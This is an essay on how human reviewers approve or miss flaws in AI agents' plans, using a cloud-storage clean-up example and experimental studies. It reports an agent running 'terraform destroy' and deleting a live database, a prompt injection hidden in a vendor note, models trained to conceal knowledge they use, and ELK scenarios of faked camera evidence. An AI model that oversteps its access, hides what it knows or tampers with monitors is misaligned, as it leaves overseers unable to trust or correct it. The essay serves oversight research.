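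Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did some extra checking in 91% of cases, compared with 92% before, and their average confidence fell only from 4.2 to 4.1, but they chose and interpreted their checks better. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the gain in choosing relevant checks was not.

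An obvious failure may also briefly make people more attentive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the pattern needs a larger test.

### What carries over from finished work to plans

The 39% does not estimate how many flawed plans a reviewer would catch. A programmer can run finished code and look at the output, but a plan has produced nothing yet, so some mistakes are harder to find in a plan. Others may be easier to find, because a plan is usually shorter than the work that follows from it and a reviewer can question the whole approach before getting lost in the details. The participants also worked on small exercises with defects that the researchers had chosen, and they faced no consequences for missing one.

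The difference between general and well-aimed checks does carry over, because it follows from what evidence is. A check is informative only if a flawed plan is less likely to pass it than a sound one. Let *b* be the share of plans that are flawed and *m* the chance that a flawed plan passes the check, and suppose that sound plans always pass. Among the plans that pass, the share with a flaw is

*bm* / (*bm* + 1 − *b*).

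If 10% of plans are flawed and a reviewer's check misses 90% of the flaws, 9.1% of the plans that pass are still flawed, so the reviewer has learned almost nothing from a pass. If the check misses only 10% of the flaws, the figure drops to 1.1%. The reviewer may feel equally reassured in either case.

A reviewer learns little about whether the storage plan is sound by rereading it, confirming that $9,500 and $3,100 make $12,600, or asking the agent whether it is sure. The sum would be correct even if both savings figures were wrong. Reviewers have fewer chances to discover a problem in a plan by running something, so they have to decide more deliberately what evidence to look for.

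Anyone supervising the reviewers also needs to distinguish how well they detect bad plans from how active or confident they are. Logs of clicks and reading times measure activity, and questionnaires measure confidence. To measure detection, supervisors must know which plans were bad, which usually means planting flaws in some of them.

### Prompting reviewers to question a plan

A limited search found no 2026 experiment on how well people review plans from current models. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), which used plans from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and collected data in July and August 2025. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can continue, here by making them answer a question about the plan.

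The 214 participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. After giving a first opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

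People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those prompted to consider a failed step, but neither group differed reliably from people given no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not reliably improve detection of flaws either.

The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts this result. It puts the four groups in exactly the reverse order, with the assumption group giving the least accurate feedback, and it also reverses the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers in that analysis, which would explain both reversals, but the paper does not discuss the contradiction.

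The experiment is also an imperfect test of plan approval because participants could see the finished draft. In separate interviews with 12 people, four began with the plan, five went to the draft first, and three used the plan mainly for reference. Ghosh and colleagues' study does not show whether a question about assumptions helps someone who can see only the plan.

### Writing down the test before reading the plan

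The evidence on where reviews go wrong suggests a two-part procedure. Before opening the plan, the reviewer writes down what a correct plan must contain. Then, for each step that matters, the reviewer asks what observation would show the step to be wrong, and looks for it. None of these experiments tested the procedure, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

The order matters because a missing item is hard to notice in a tidy list. A reviewer who reads the plan first tends to ask whether each line makes sense. In the currency task, a participant who had first written "two exchanges, so two top-level steps" would have had something to compare with the plan's single step. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study worked this way. They noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior" and then ran a test, which failed.

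The second step of the storage plan would move the company's logs to a cheaper class of storage and save $3,100 a month. Before reading it, the reviewer might write that a good plan for moving logs must state:

- which logs would move, and how old they are;
- who reads them, how often and how quickly they need them;
- the full monthly cost afterwards, including the cost of reading the logs;
- how to move them back, and at what price.

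The plan gives only the saving, so the reviewer sends it back for the rest. Soldani's handbook for Claude Code includes an exercise on the mistake of accepting a plan because it is well written. For this stage, Soldani suggests asking which files the plan cites as evidence, what the agent declined to inspect and why, and whether the next step is reversible without a backup. A good answer includes details that the agent could have learned only by looking, such as file counts and date ranges. The reviewer should still confirm one or two of these details, because plan mode restricts Claude's actions but doesn't prevent it from making false claims.

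Suppose the agent replies that there are 200,000 gigabytes (GB) of logs. Ordinary storage costs 2 cents per GB a month and the cheaper class costs 0.45 cents, so the move would indeed save $3,100. But the cheaper class also charges 3 cents for every GB read. Even without usage figures, the reviewer can now work out how much reading would make the plan miss its target. The two steps together save $600 more than the company's target of $12,000, and $600 pays for reading 20,000 GB, so the plan falls short if people and programs read more than that in a month.

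| Claim | Check that would pass either way | Observation that would show the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The move saves enough to meet the target | The price difference multiplied by 200,000 GB is $3,100 | Access records show more than 20,000 GB of reading a month |
| Nobody needs the logs quickly | The agent describes them as rarely used | A test file takes longer to open than the security team can wait |
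| Programs that use the logs will keep working | The plan has a step called "verify" | A security search can't find a test file in the new location |
| The company can reverse the move | The provider's website says that customers can move files back | A test file won't move back, or the price for all of them is too high |

The reviewer can do much of this without approving the plan. Access records already exist, and a colleague can try the cheaper storage class with a copy of one file. The reviewer can also calculate the price of going back. Reading all 200,000 GB would cost $6,000, or nearly two months of the promised savings.

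In this example, the access records show that a security program searches the latest 30 days of logs, about 20,000 GB, four times a month. Reading 80,000 GB a month would cost $2,400 and reduce the saving from $3,100 to $700. The whole plan would then save $10,200 a month, $1,800 short of the target, even though every figure in the original version was correct.

Given this observation, the company could repair the step by leaving the latest 30 days of logs where they are and moving the other 180,000 GB. That would save $2,790 a month, with almost no charges for reading. With the snapshot deletions, the total saving would be $12,290 a month. Keeping the sixty protected snapshots would reduce it to about $12,050, which still meets the target.

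This much work makes sense for a step that is expensive or hard to reverse, but would be excessive for renaming a file. The reviewer also doesn't need to know everything in advance. A reviewer who had never heard of the security program would still see its 80,000 GB in the access records. But the reviewer would find no such warning there about the sixty snapshots, because a company can have a duty to keep files that nobody opens.

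## Finding consequences that the plan does not state

The reviewer found the fault in the log step because the plan mentioned the logs, which gave the reviewer something to look up. Nothing in the plan points to the sixty protected records. Their loss is a hidden consequence, an effect of carrying out the plan that the text does not state and the reviewer does not infer. Reviewers can find some hidden consequences by reading more carefully, but the text contains no clue to others.

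### Why a consequence can be missing

The agent may not know a relevant fact. In the storage example, it may never have opened the retention register, which lists the records the company must keep by law. Its plan would then read the same as if no such records existed. Rereading the plan won't reveal that sixty snapshots are protected, but a careful reader may notice that it doesn't mention legal duties, which is a good reason to check the register.

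Or the agent may know the fact and leave it out. Suppose 60 lines of the listing it read had the label "legal hold", and it didn't mention the labels because the user had asked only about cost. Its plan could be identical to the plan of an agent that had never seen them, so the reviewer can't tell from the text which case this is. The reviewer could find out from the session record, which would show what the agent had read. The reviewer can also ask the agent whether any snapshot has a warning.

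Direct questions don't always reveal the information a model is using. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact in their replies but deny knowing it when asked. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then used another language model as an auditor to guess the secret. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of an answer for the trained model to continue. The researchers could check the auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets, whereas someone reviewing an ordinary plan doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

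Other consequences arise only when steps combine. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a damaging example. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems. Terraform lists the systems it manages in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of his existing systems and began creating duplicates. He stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

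While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that described the live systems of his online course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automated snapshots. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake had only produced duplicates. The live database was deleted because the agent replaced the state file and then ran a command that deletes the resources listed in that file.

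A careful reader could have caught this in a plan that listed both steps, but only if they knew how the steps interact. Grigorev hadn't noticed the agent unpacking the archive.

Consequences can also depend on how other people respond. If the latest logs are left in place and the sixty protected snapshots are kept, the storage plan saves about $12,050 a month, only $50 more than the target. Other teams might hear about the deletions and start keeping their own copies in ordinary storage. At 2 cents per GB, 2,500 GB of copies would cancel the extra $50 in savings. A plan can list the teams it affects, but the reviewer has to ask them what they would do.

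| Why the consequence is hidden | Storage example | Can careful reading reveal it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't know a fact | It never opened the retention register | No, though a reader may notice that the plan ignores legal duties | The register |
| The agent knew a fact and left it out | It saw "legal hold" on 60 snapshots | No | The record of what the agent read, and its answers to direct questions |
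| Steps combine | Two snapshots on the list are each other's only backup | Sometimes, if the plan gives exact steps and the reader knows how they interact | A rehearsal of the steps in order |
| Other people respond | Teams start making their own copies | Only in part, because the plan may show whom it affects | The people affected |

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an action can break a user's rules. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the proposed action itself. A cumulative violation becomes visible only when the reviewer connects the action to earlier events.

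In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions that an attacker hid in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user allows the tool and approves of the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

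The researchers tested how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's rules, which gave 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

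| What the screen showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

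In the invoice case, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the disclosure with the user's rule.

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 when the screen stated the combined consequence. After adjustment, that last difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the statement may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. People did decide faster with it than with the log. Volunteers also approved fewer of the 120 legitimate requests when the screen stated the combined consequence (103) than when it showed the short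 description (110).

The combined statement did not help volunteers when a violation depended on a link across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement, though 30 requests per screen are too few to establish whether the statement helps in these cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when information passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

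The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and half the requests were harmful, a far higher share than most reviewers would meet. The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequence. Outside an experiment, software has to work out the consequence and can get it wrong.

The researchers separately tested such software, which records the agent's tool calls and tracks where each file came from. A file made from two others inherits at least the sources of both. The software keeps a source on the list even if the agent copied nothing from it, so that sensitive material can't drop out of the history. In 120 test cases that broke a rule, it raised 107 correct alerts, missed seven violations and returned "unknown" in six cases. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and 16 when they removed its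 memory of earlier events.

The agents in both experiments had already started work, so there was a record to consult, which a reviewer of a plan doesn't have. Before the agent starts, `report.csv` doesn't exist, and the agent may not have read the vendor's note. A plan to "prepare the report and send it to the auditor" could describe either the permitted version or the forbidden one. The reviewer can ask for the source of every output, such as "`report.csv`: totals only, calculated from the invoices", but the answer only states what the agent is supposed to do, and someone has to check later that it did. At this stage the reviewer can only check the starting position, including what the files contain and who has access to them. For the storage plan, that is enough to find the sixty records, because the snapshots and the register already exist.

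### Seeing a consequence without giving it weight

A reviewer may know about a harmful side effect and still choose the plan that causes it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between plans for repairing damage caused by an AI agent. They collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of plans from 230 people with programming skills. Participants read about the damage, rated both plans on eight qualities using a five-point scale, and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out.

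The researchers then estimated how each quality affected the choice when the other seven stayed the same. A coefficient of 0.258 for speed means that one extra point multiplied the odds of choosing a plan by *e*^0.258, or about 1.29. The table shows five of the eight qualities.

| Quality | Coefficient | Change in the odds for one extra point | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | +29% | 0.001 |
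| Focus on the core problem | 0.249 | +28% | 0.002 |
| Avoiding new harms | 0.089 | +9% | 0.357 |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | −2% | 0.804 |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | −27% | 0.002 |

People preferred fast, narrowly aimed plans and were less likely to choose thorough ones. Whether a plan avoided side harms had no statistically significant effect on their choices, but this doesn't show that people ignored those harms. The standard error of 0.096 gives a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.28, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of speed.

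Some participants may also have used the scale for side harms backwards, because the question asked whether a plan caused any, but a high score meant that the plan avoided them. The estimate for likelihood of success also calls for caution, since people presumably care whether a repair will work. When two people rated the same pair, their agreement score was 0.15, not far above chance.

Speed also matters more in an emergency than in a routine storage clean-up, so these preferences may not carry over to ordinary plans. Still, the result for thoroughness suggests that if an agent offers either to delete the snapshots tonight or to spend three days checking them against the register first, the slower plan may look worse because it deals with more of the problem. To guard against this, a reviewer can decide which consequences would rule out a plan, and only then compare the plans on speed.

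### When a bad outcome looks the same as a good one

A reviewer who wants to avoid harm may see no sign of it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. For each possible sequence of actions, a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out a sequence that they rate highly. That sequence might stop a thief, but it might instead leave a fake diamond in place of the real one, or tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be there.

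Let *o*(*a*) be the predicted video for a plan *a*, and let *V* be the reviewer's judgement of a video, so that the plan's score is *V*(*o*(*a*)). If plans *a* and *b* lead to identical videos, then *V*(*o*(*a*)) = *V*(*o*(*b*)), even if *a* protects the diamond and *b* loses it. The reviewer can't tell the plans apart by studying the video more closely, and the scores don't favor *a* when a system searches for high-scoring plans.

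The storage plan's only test of success, next month's bill, has the same weakness. The bill will fall by about $9,500 whether or not the deleted snapshots included the sixty protected records. No program opens those records, so losing them won't make anything stop working.

In the vault example, however, the model seems to have information that the reviewer lacks. To predict that the camera will show a convincing fake, it must somehow represent that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions using the model's internal representations. The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones.

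Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the model's own understanding into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever the person is right, so those cases can't show which one the training produced. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes. Their answers differ when the video would fool a person, which is when the reviewer most needs an honest answer.

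One reply is to install more cameras and watch them more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but expect that a sufficiently capable system might defeat them. They also think it is dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect against one's own AI. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) presents a somewhat more optimistic view of using several measurements. Real and faked success may produce the measurements in structurally different ways, which software could learn to detect, though the paper calls this view "quite speculative".

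A reviewer could also reject any plan that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues answer that such plans might work so well that somebody would use them anyway. This is a serious worry about competition between AI developers, but it is not a reason for an individual reviewer to approve one. A company that can't follow its agent's storage plan can reject it and keep paying the full bill.

Other proposals would use AI assistants to improve the reviewer's understanding. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges between them. Christiano and colleagues argue that this approach could fail even if the assistants are honest, because training might give the vault's model some knowledge far more easily than any assistant could explain it in terms people understand. The reviewer would then still be unable to recognise a trick based on that knowledge.

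In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the paper, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. For example, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until the camera can no longer catch the movement. A human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" between the last attempt the camera catches and the first it misses, while an honest reporter would say "stolen" both times. The counterexample is a model that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the model's internal state very little but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

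Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, so their counterexamples don't show that present-day agents hide what they know. Some experiments have recovered knowledge that models failed to express. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which simple probes found correct answers in a model's internal activity when its output was wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes several such results as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

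Reviewers still have no general tool for this. By October 2024, the Alignment Research Center had dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 paper, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It had turned to the method in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which is meant to distinguish a model that predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there from one that predicts it because someone will tamper with the camera. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026, Christiano says that when a model fails, people have no way to tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. He gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. His pessimism is compatible with the successful probes, because a probe tests for something that someone has thought to ask about, and nobody in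 the storage example thought to ask about the sixty records.

### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

The reviewer of an ordinary plan has an advantage over the owner of the vault, because much of the evidence is in systems that the agent neither built nor controls. The reviewer can start with a dry run, in which software reports what a command would do without making the change. For the snapshot step, this could show the identifiers of all 2,400 snapshots and warn that the deletion skips the trash, but it wouldn't show which snapshots the law protects. The reviewer can also have someone run the steps on a copy of the system, which may reveal programs that depend on the deleted data.

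A dry run of a step must start from the state that the earlier steps will leave. A preview of `terraform destroy` should have listed only the duplicates before the agent unpacked Grigorev's archive, but would have included the live database afterwards. Testing each command separately against the current system can therefore miss harm that the commands would do in sequence.

The list of affected things should come from the system, not from the agent. Hossain and colleagues' recorder, for example, never reads the agent's description of its own actions. Grigorev's first warning also came from such a list. Terraform showed that it was creating many resources that should already have existed, so he stopped the run. Later he relied on the agent's statement that it had identified the duplicates, which gave him no comparable warning.

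A system's list can be wrong too, as Terraform's was when the state file was missing, so the reviewer needs to know what the list is based on and what it can't cover. Suppose the storage service records which disk each snapshot came from, and the retention register names the disks whose records the company must keep. A colleague compares the two for the 200 snapshots that have no other copy. Fifty come from disks on the register, 135 from disks that the legal department has cleared, and 15 from disks that neither list mentions. If the other ten protected snapshots are among those 15, a list that labels every snapshot either "protected" or "safe" could lead the company to delete them.

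For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues' software can return "unknown" as a separate answer. With an incomplete record of events, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Blocking every unknown case is safer, but agents then completed 77% of harmless tasks with the incomplete record, compared with at least 83% when the record was complete. The researchers suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing. In the storage example, that person would have to check 15 snapshots instead of 200.

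The reviewer can also search the plan for steps that nobody could undo. This helps even with consequences that the reviewer hasn't thought of, because people who discover them later can still reverse a step that can be undone. For each step, the reviewer asks what the company would need to reverse it, and whether the plan would destroy that too. Grigorev had counted on automated backups, but the command that destroyed his database also deleted them. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

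He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to confirm that it works.

Being able to undo an action also helps when its effects depend on other people. If the company moves the snapshots to the trash instead of deleting them permanently, it has 30 days to tell other teams what it has removed, hear their objections and see whether they start making copies. But the company can't take back the invoice rows once the auditor has read them. Before approving that plan, the reviewer has to decide what the file may contain and require someone to inspect it before the agent sends it.

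## Separating what a plan would do from how it is described

Even after somebody has found the sixty protected records, the reviewer's decision may depend on how the plan describes them. The snapshot step could read in either of these ways:

- "Delete 2,400 old snapshots, 97.5% of which are redundant."
- "Delete 2,400 old snapshots, 60 of which hold the only copies of records the company must keep."

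Both sentences are true, and the agent would run the same command in either case, but a reviewer might well approve the first and reject the second. This would be a presentation effect, a change in the decision caused by how the plan is described and not by what it would do.

### Changing only the description

To test for a presentation effect, a researcher keeps the plan's actions fixed, writes two accurate descriptions of them and shows each one to a different group of reviewers, assigned at random. The groups have to be different because somebody who has read both versions knows everything that either one conveys. If *a* stands for the actions and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the descriptions, the effect is

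P(approve | *a*, *d*₁) − P(approve | *a*, *d*₂).

Suppose that 34 of 40 reviewers approve the storage plan when they read that 97.5% of the snapshots are redundant, and 10 of 40 approve it when they read that 60 are the only copies. The effect of the description is 85% − 25%, or 60 percentage points.

A difference in how often reviewers approve unsound plans under two wordings doesn't alone show which wording is better, because alarming descriptions would also make reviewers reject sound plans more often. A company would need to compare the approval rates for both sound and unsound plans under each wording.

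Hossain and colleagues came close to running this test, since two of their four approval screens showed the same facts arranged differently. But their volunteers judged single requests in the middle of a task, so the small and uncertain difference in results between those two screens doesn't show how rewording a whole plan would affect people's decisions.

Checking that a plan is truthful would not remove the problem, because both versions of the snapshot step would pass. Readers tend to assume that the figure a writer chose to include is the one that matters. "97.5%" encourages them to judge the step by the typical snapshot, when the harm depends entirely on the other 2.5%. The word "redundant" is also ambiguous, because it covers 2,200 snapshots that have another copy and 140 that have no other copy but that the company has no duty to keep.

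The two versions, however, contain different information. A reviewer can work out from the first that 60 snapshots are not redundant, but not that the law protects them. Somebody who approves the first and rejects the second may therefore be reasoning sensibly both times. A change of mind is harder to defend when the descriptions are equivalent, such as "approving saves $9,500 a month" and "refusing costs $9,500 a month". A reviewer can deal with equivalent wordings by comparing them side by side, but that won't supply a missing fact.

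### Gains, losses and easy reading

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on equivalent descriptions. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% took the certain one. A replication project led by Klein (2014) repeated the problem in 36 samples and found the same pattern, though weaker.

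So people tend to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses. In the storage example, "stop losing $9,500 a month" might make a risky deletion look more acceptable than "save $9,500 a month". The size of the effect could be very different from that in the disease problem, because the two options there had the same expected number of deaths, and the storage plan doesn't offer options with equal expected outcomes.

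Having an AI model make the decision would not necessarily remove the effect of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a problem of this kind. In an edited version of the task, all 1,000 of its responses favoured the certain option, whatever the wording. But the loss wording lowered the probability the model assigned to the risky option by 14 percentage points when the certain option came first and by 7 when it came second. This shift is the opposite of the usual human pattern, and it could not be seen from the model's choices alone.

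Descriptions can also differ in how easy they are to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short factual claims in colours that were easy or hard to see against the background, and people were more likely to judge the easily visible ones true. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Reviewers could likewise trust a plan more because it is well written. This complicates the design of approval screens, because reviewers need plans they can read.

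What reviewers are told about the AI that wrote a plan may also affect their decision. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) controlled for the underlying model while varying how its capabilities were described to users, and concluded that their ratings reflected expectations more than performance. A company could easily apply this finding by leaving the model's name and benchmark scores off the approval screen, unless the reviewer needs them for the decision.

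### What comes first, and what happens if nobody objects

Seeing a plan before forming a view can influence a reviewer's decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw an AI system's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. The order of information within a plan might matter too, though those experiments did not test this. If the storage plan opens with the $9,500 saving, the reviewer may already be leaning towards approval when they reach the deletion, and see it as necessary for the saving.

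A default is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses another. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, but when being a donor was the default, 82% remained donors. Some may have read the default as a recommendation, and others may not have wanted to bother changing it.

Agents set defaults whenever they fill a gap in their instructions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lets users edit its plan first. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and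 estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. On a children's museum's website, which listed every price on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the same family did live in Washington. The agent was taking the easiest path on each site.

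The study shows how easily a default can escape notice, but it had no comparison group that chose the residency status explicitly, so it can't show how much the default changed people's decisions. The storage plan contains at least two defaults that the user didn't ask for, the 180-day age limit and the permanent deletion.

### Weak alternatives and missing facts

An agent may offer several plans, and adding a poor one can make another look better. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found this in choices between consumer products. Adding an option that was clearly worse than one product, but not clearly worse than its rival, increased the first product's share. Suppose the agent proposes these three versions of the storage plan, with the log step repaired:

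| Option | Monthly saving | Time needed | Checked against the retention register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete everything tonight | $12,290 | One night | No |
| B: delete everything in stages and move fewer logs | $12,150 | Two days | No |
| C: check first and keep the 60 | $12,050 | Three days | Yes |

Option B is slower than A, saves less and is no safer, so nobody should choose it. But including it makes A look better by comparison and draws attention to time and money, on which C does worst. The reviewer can cross out any option that another one beats or equals on every point, then compare what remains with doing nothing. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that this decoy effect often disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tried them instead of reading numbers, but plans usually describe their options in words and numbers.

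Selective disclosure means telling the reviewer only true things while leaving out facts that would change the decision. In principle, a reviewer can defend against it by treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The informed players tended to reveal favourable numbers and withhold unfavourable ones, but many guessers were not suspicious enough when the other player said nothing.

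A reviewer has even less reason to be suspicious of an ordinary plan, because an agent may omit a fact unknowingly or without trying to win approval. A plan that mentions no legal duties is reassuring on that point only if the agent would have looked for them and reported what it found.

None of these experiments changed the description of an AI-written plan while keeping its actions the same. Applying their results to plan approval is therefore an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

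| Mechanism | Where the evidence comes from | How closely it resembles plan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss framing | Imagined choices about a disease | Loosely: the wording differs, but so does the kind of choice |
| Ease of reading | Short factual claims, and reports about chatbot answers | Moderately: reviewers also read fluent AI text |
| Seeing the proposal first | People deciding with AI recommendations | Fairly closely, though these were single decisions |
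| Defaults | Organ donation, and web tasks done by an agent | Fairly closely for the web tasks, which had no comparison group |
| Weak alternative | Choices between products | Loosely, and only if the agent offers several plans |
| Selective disclosure | A two-player laboratory game | Loosely: players knew that the other side might hide something |

### Whether an explanation helps the reviewer

Evidence is mixed on whether having an agent explain its plan helps people see where its reasoning goes wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accepting AI output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

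Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people ignore explanations that take as much effort to check as doing the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes their experiments, in which online workers solved mazes with help from an AI system. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty. A picture of the system's route reduced it if the picture showed where the route ran through a wall, and it helped most with the hardest mazes. Overreliance also fell when people could earn a larger bonus for correct answers.

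The two findings are compatible. The maze pictures worked because anyone could see the walls, whatever the AI system claimed about its route. In the storage example, the retention register serves the same purpose. The statement "These snapshots are old and unattached, so they are safe to delete" gives the reviewer nothing to check it against. With a list of the 200 uncopied snapshots beside the matching register entries, the reviewer could quickly see any conflict.

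A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), looked at explanations of plans. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half their plans were right. One of the GPT-4o planners gave explanations with its plans, and another let participants choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan.

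Explanations raised the share of plans that people judged correctly from 76% to 88%, but made no significant difference to their trust in the planner. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the explanations stated whether the plan was correct and participants read them before deciding. With the plain language-model planner, participants decided before learning the answer. Oddly, people given explanations still misjudged 12% of the plans. Because the explanations gave the correct answer, the experiment provides little evidence about the case that matters for presentation effects, an explanation that argues for a bad plan.

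Letting the model revise its plan may have had a more worrying effect. Participants judged 69% of these plans correctly, and their average trust after the revision was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the planner without revisions. Neither accuracy nor trust differed significantly between the two. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the revision had corrected the plan, although the same model produced both versions. A reviewer who sends a plan back with comments could make the same mistake.

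### A clearer display of the agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people miss errors in their first study, then ran two more to test whether a better display would help. In both, participants judged an answer the agent had already produced, instead of approving a plan in advance, and could look through a record of how the agent reached it.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its main steps, a short text linked each claim to evidence, and a "specification" listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used all three. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each task took almost nine minutes with the specification and six and a half with the others. Each summary was used for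 different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

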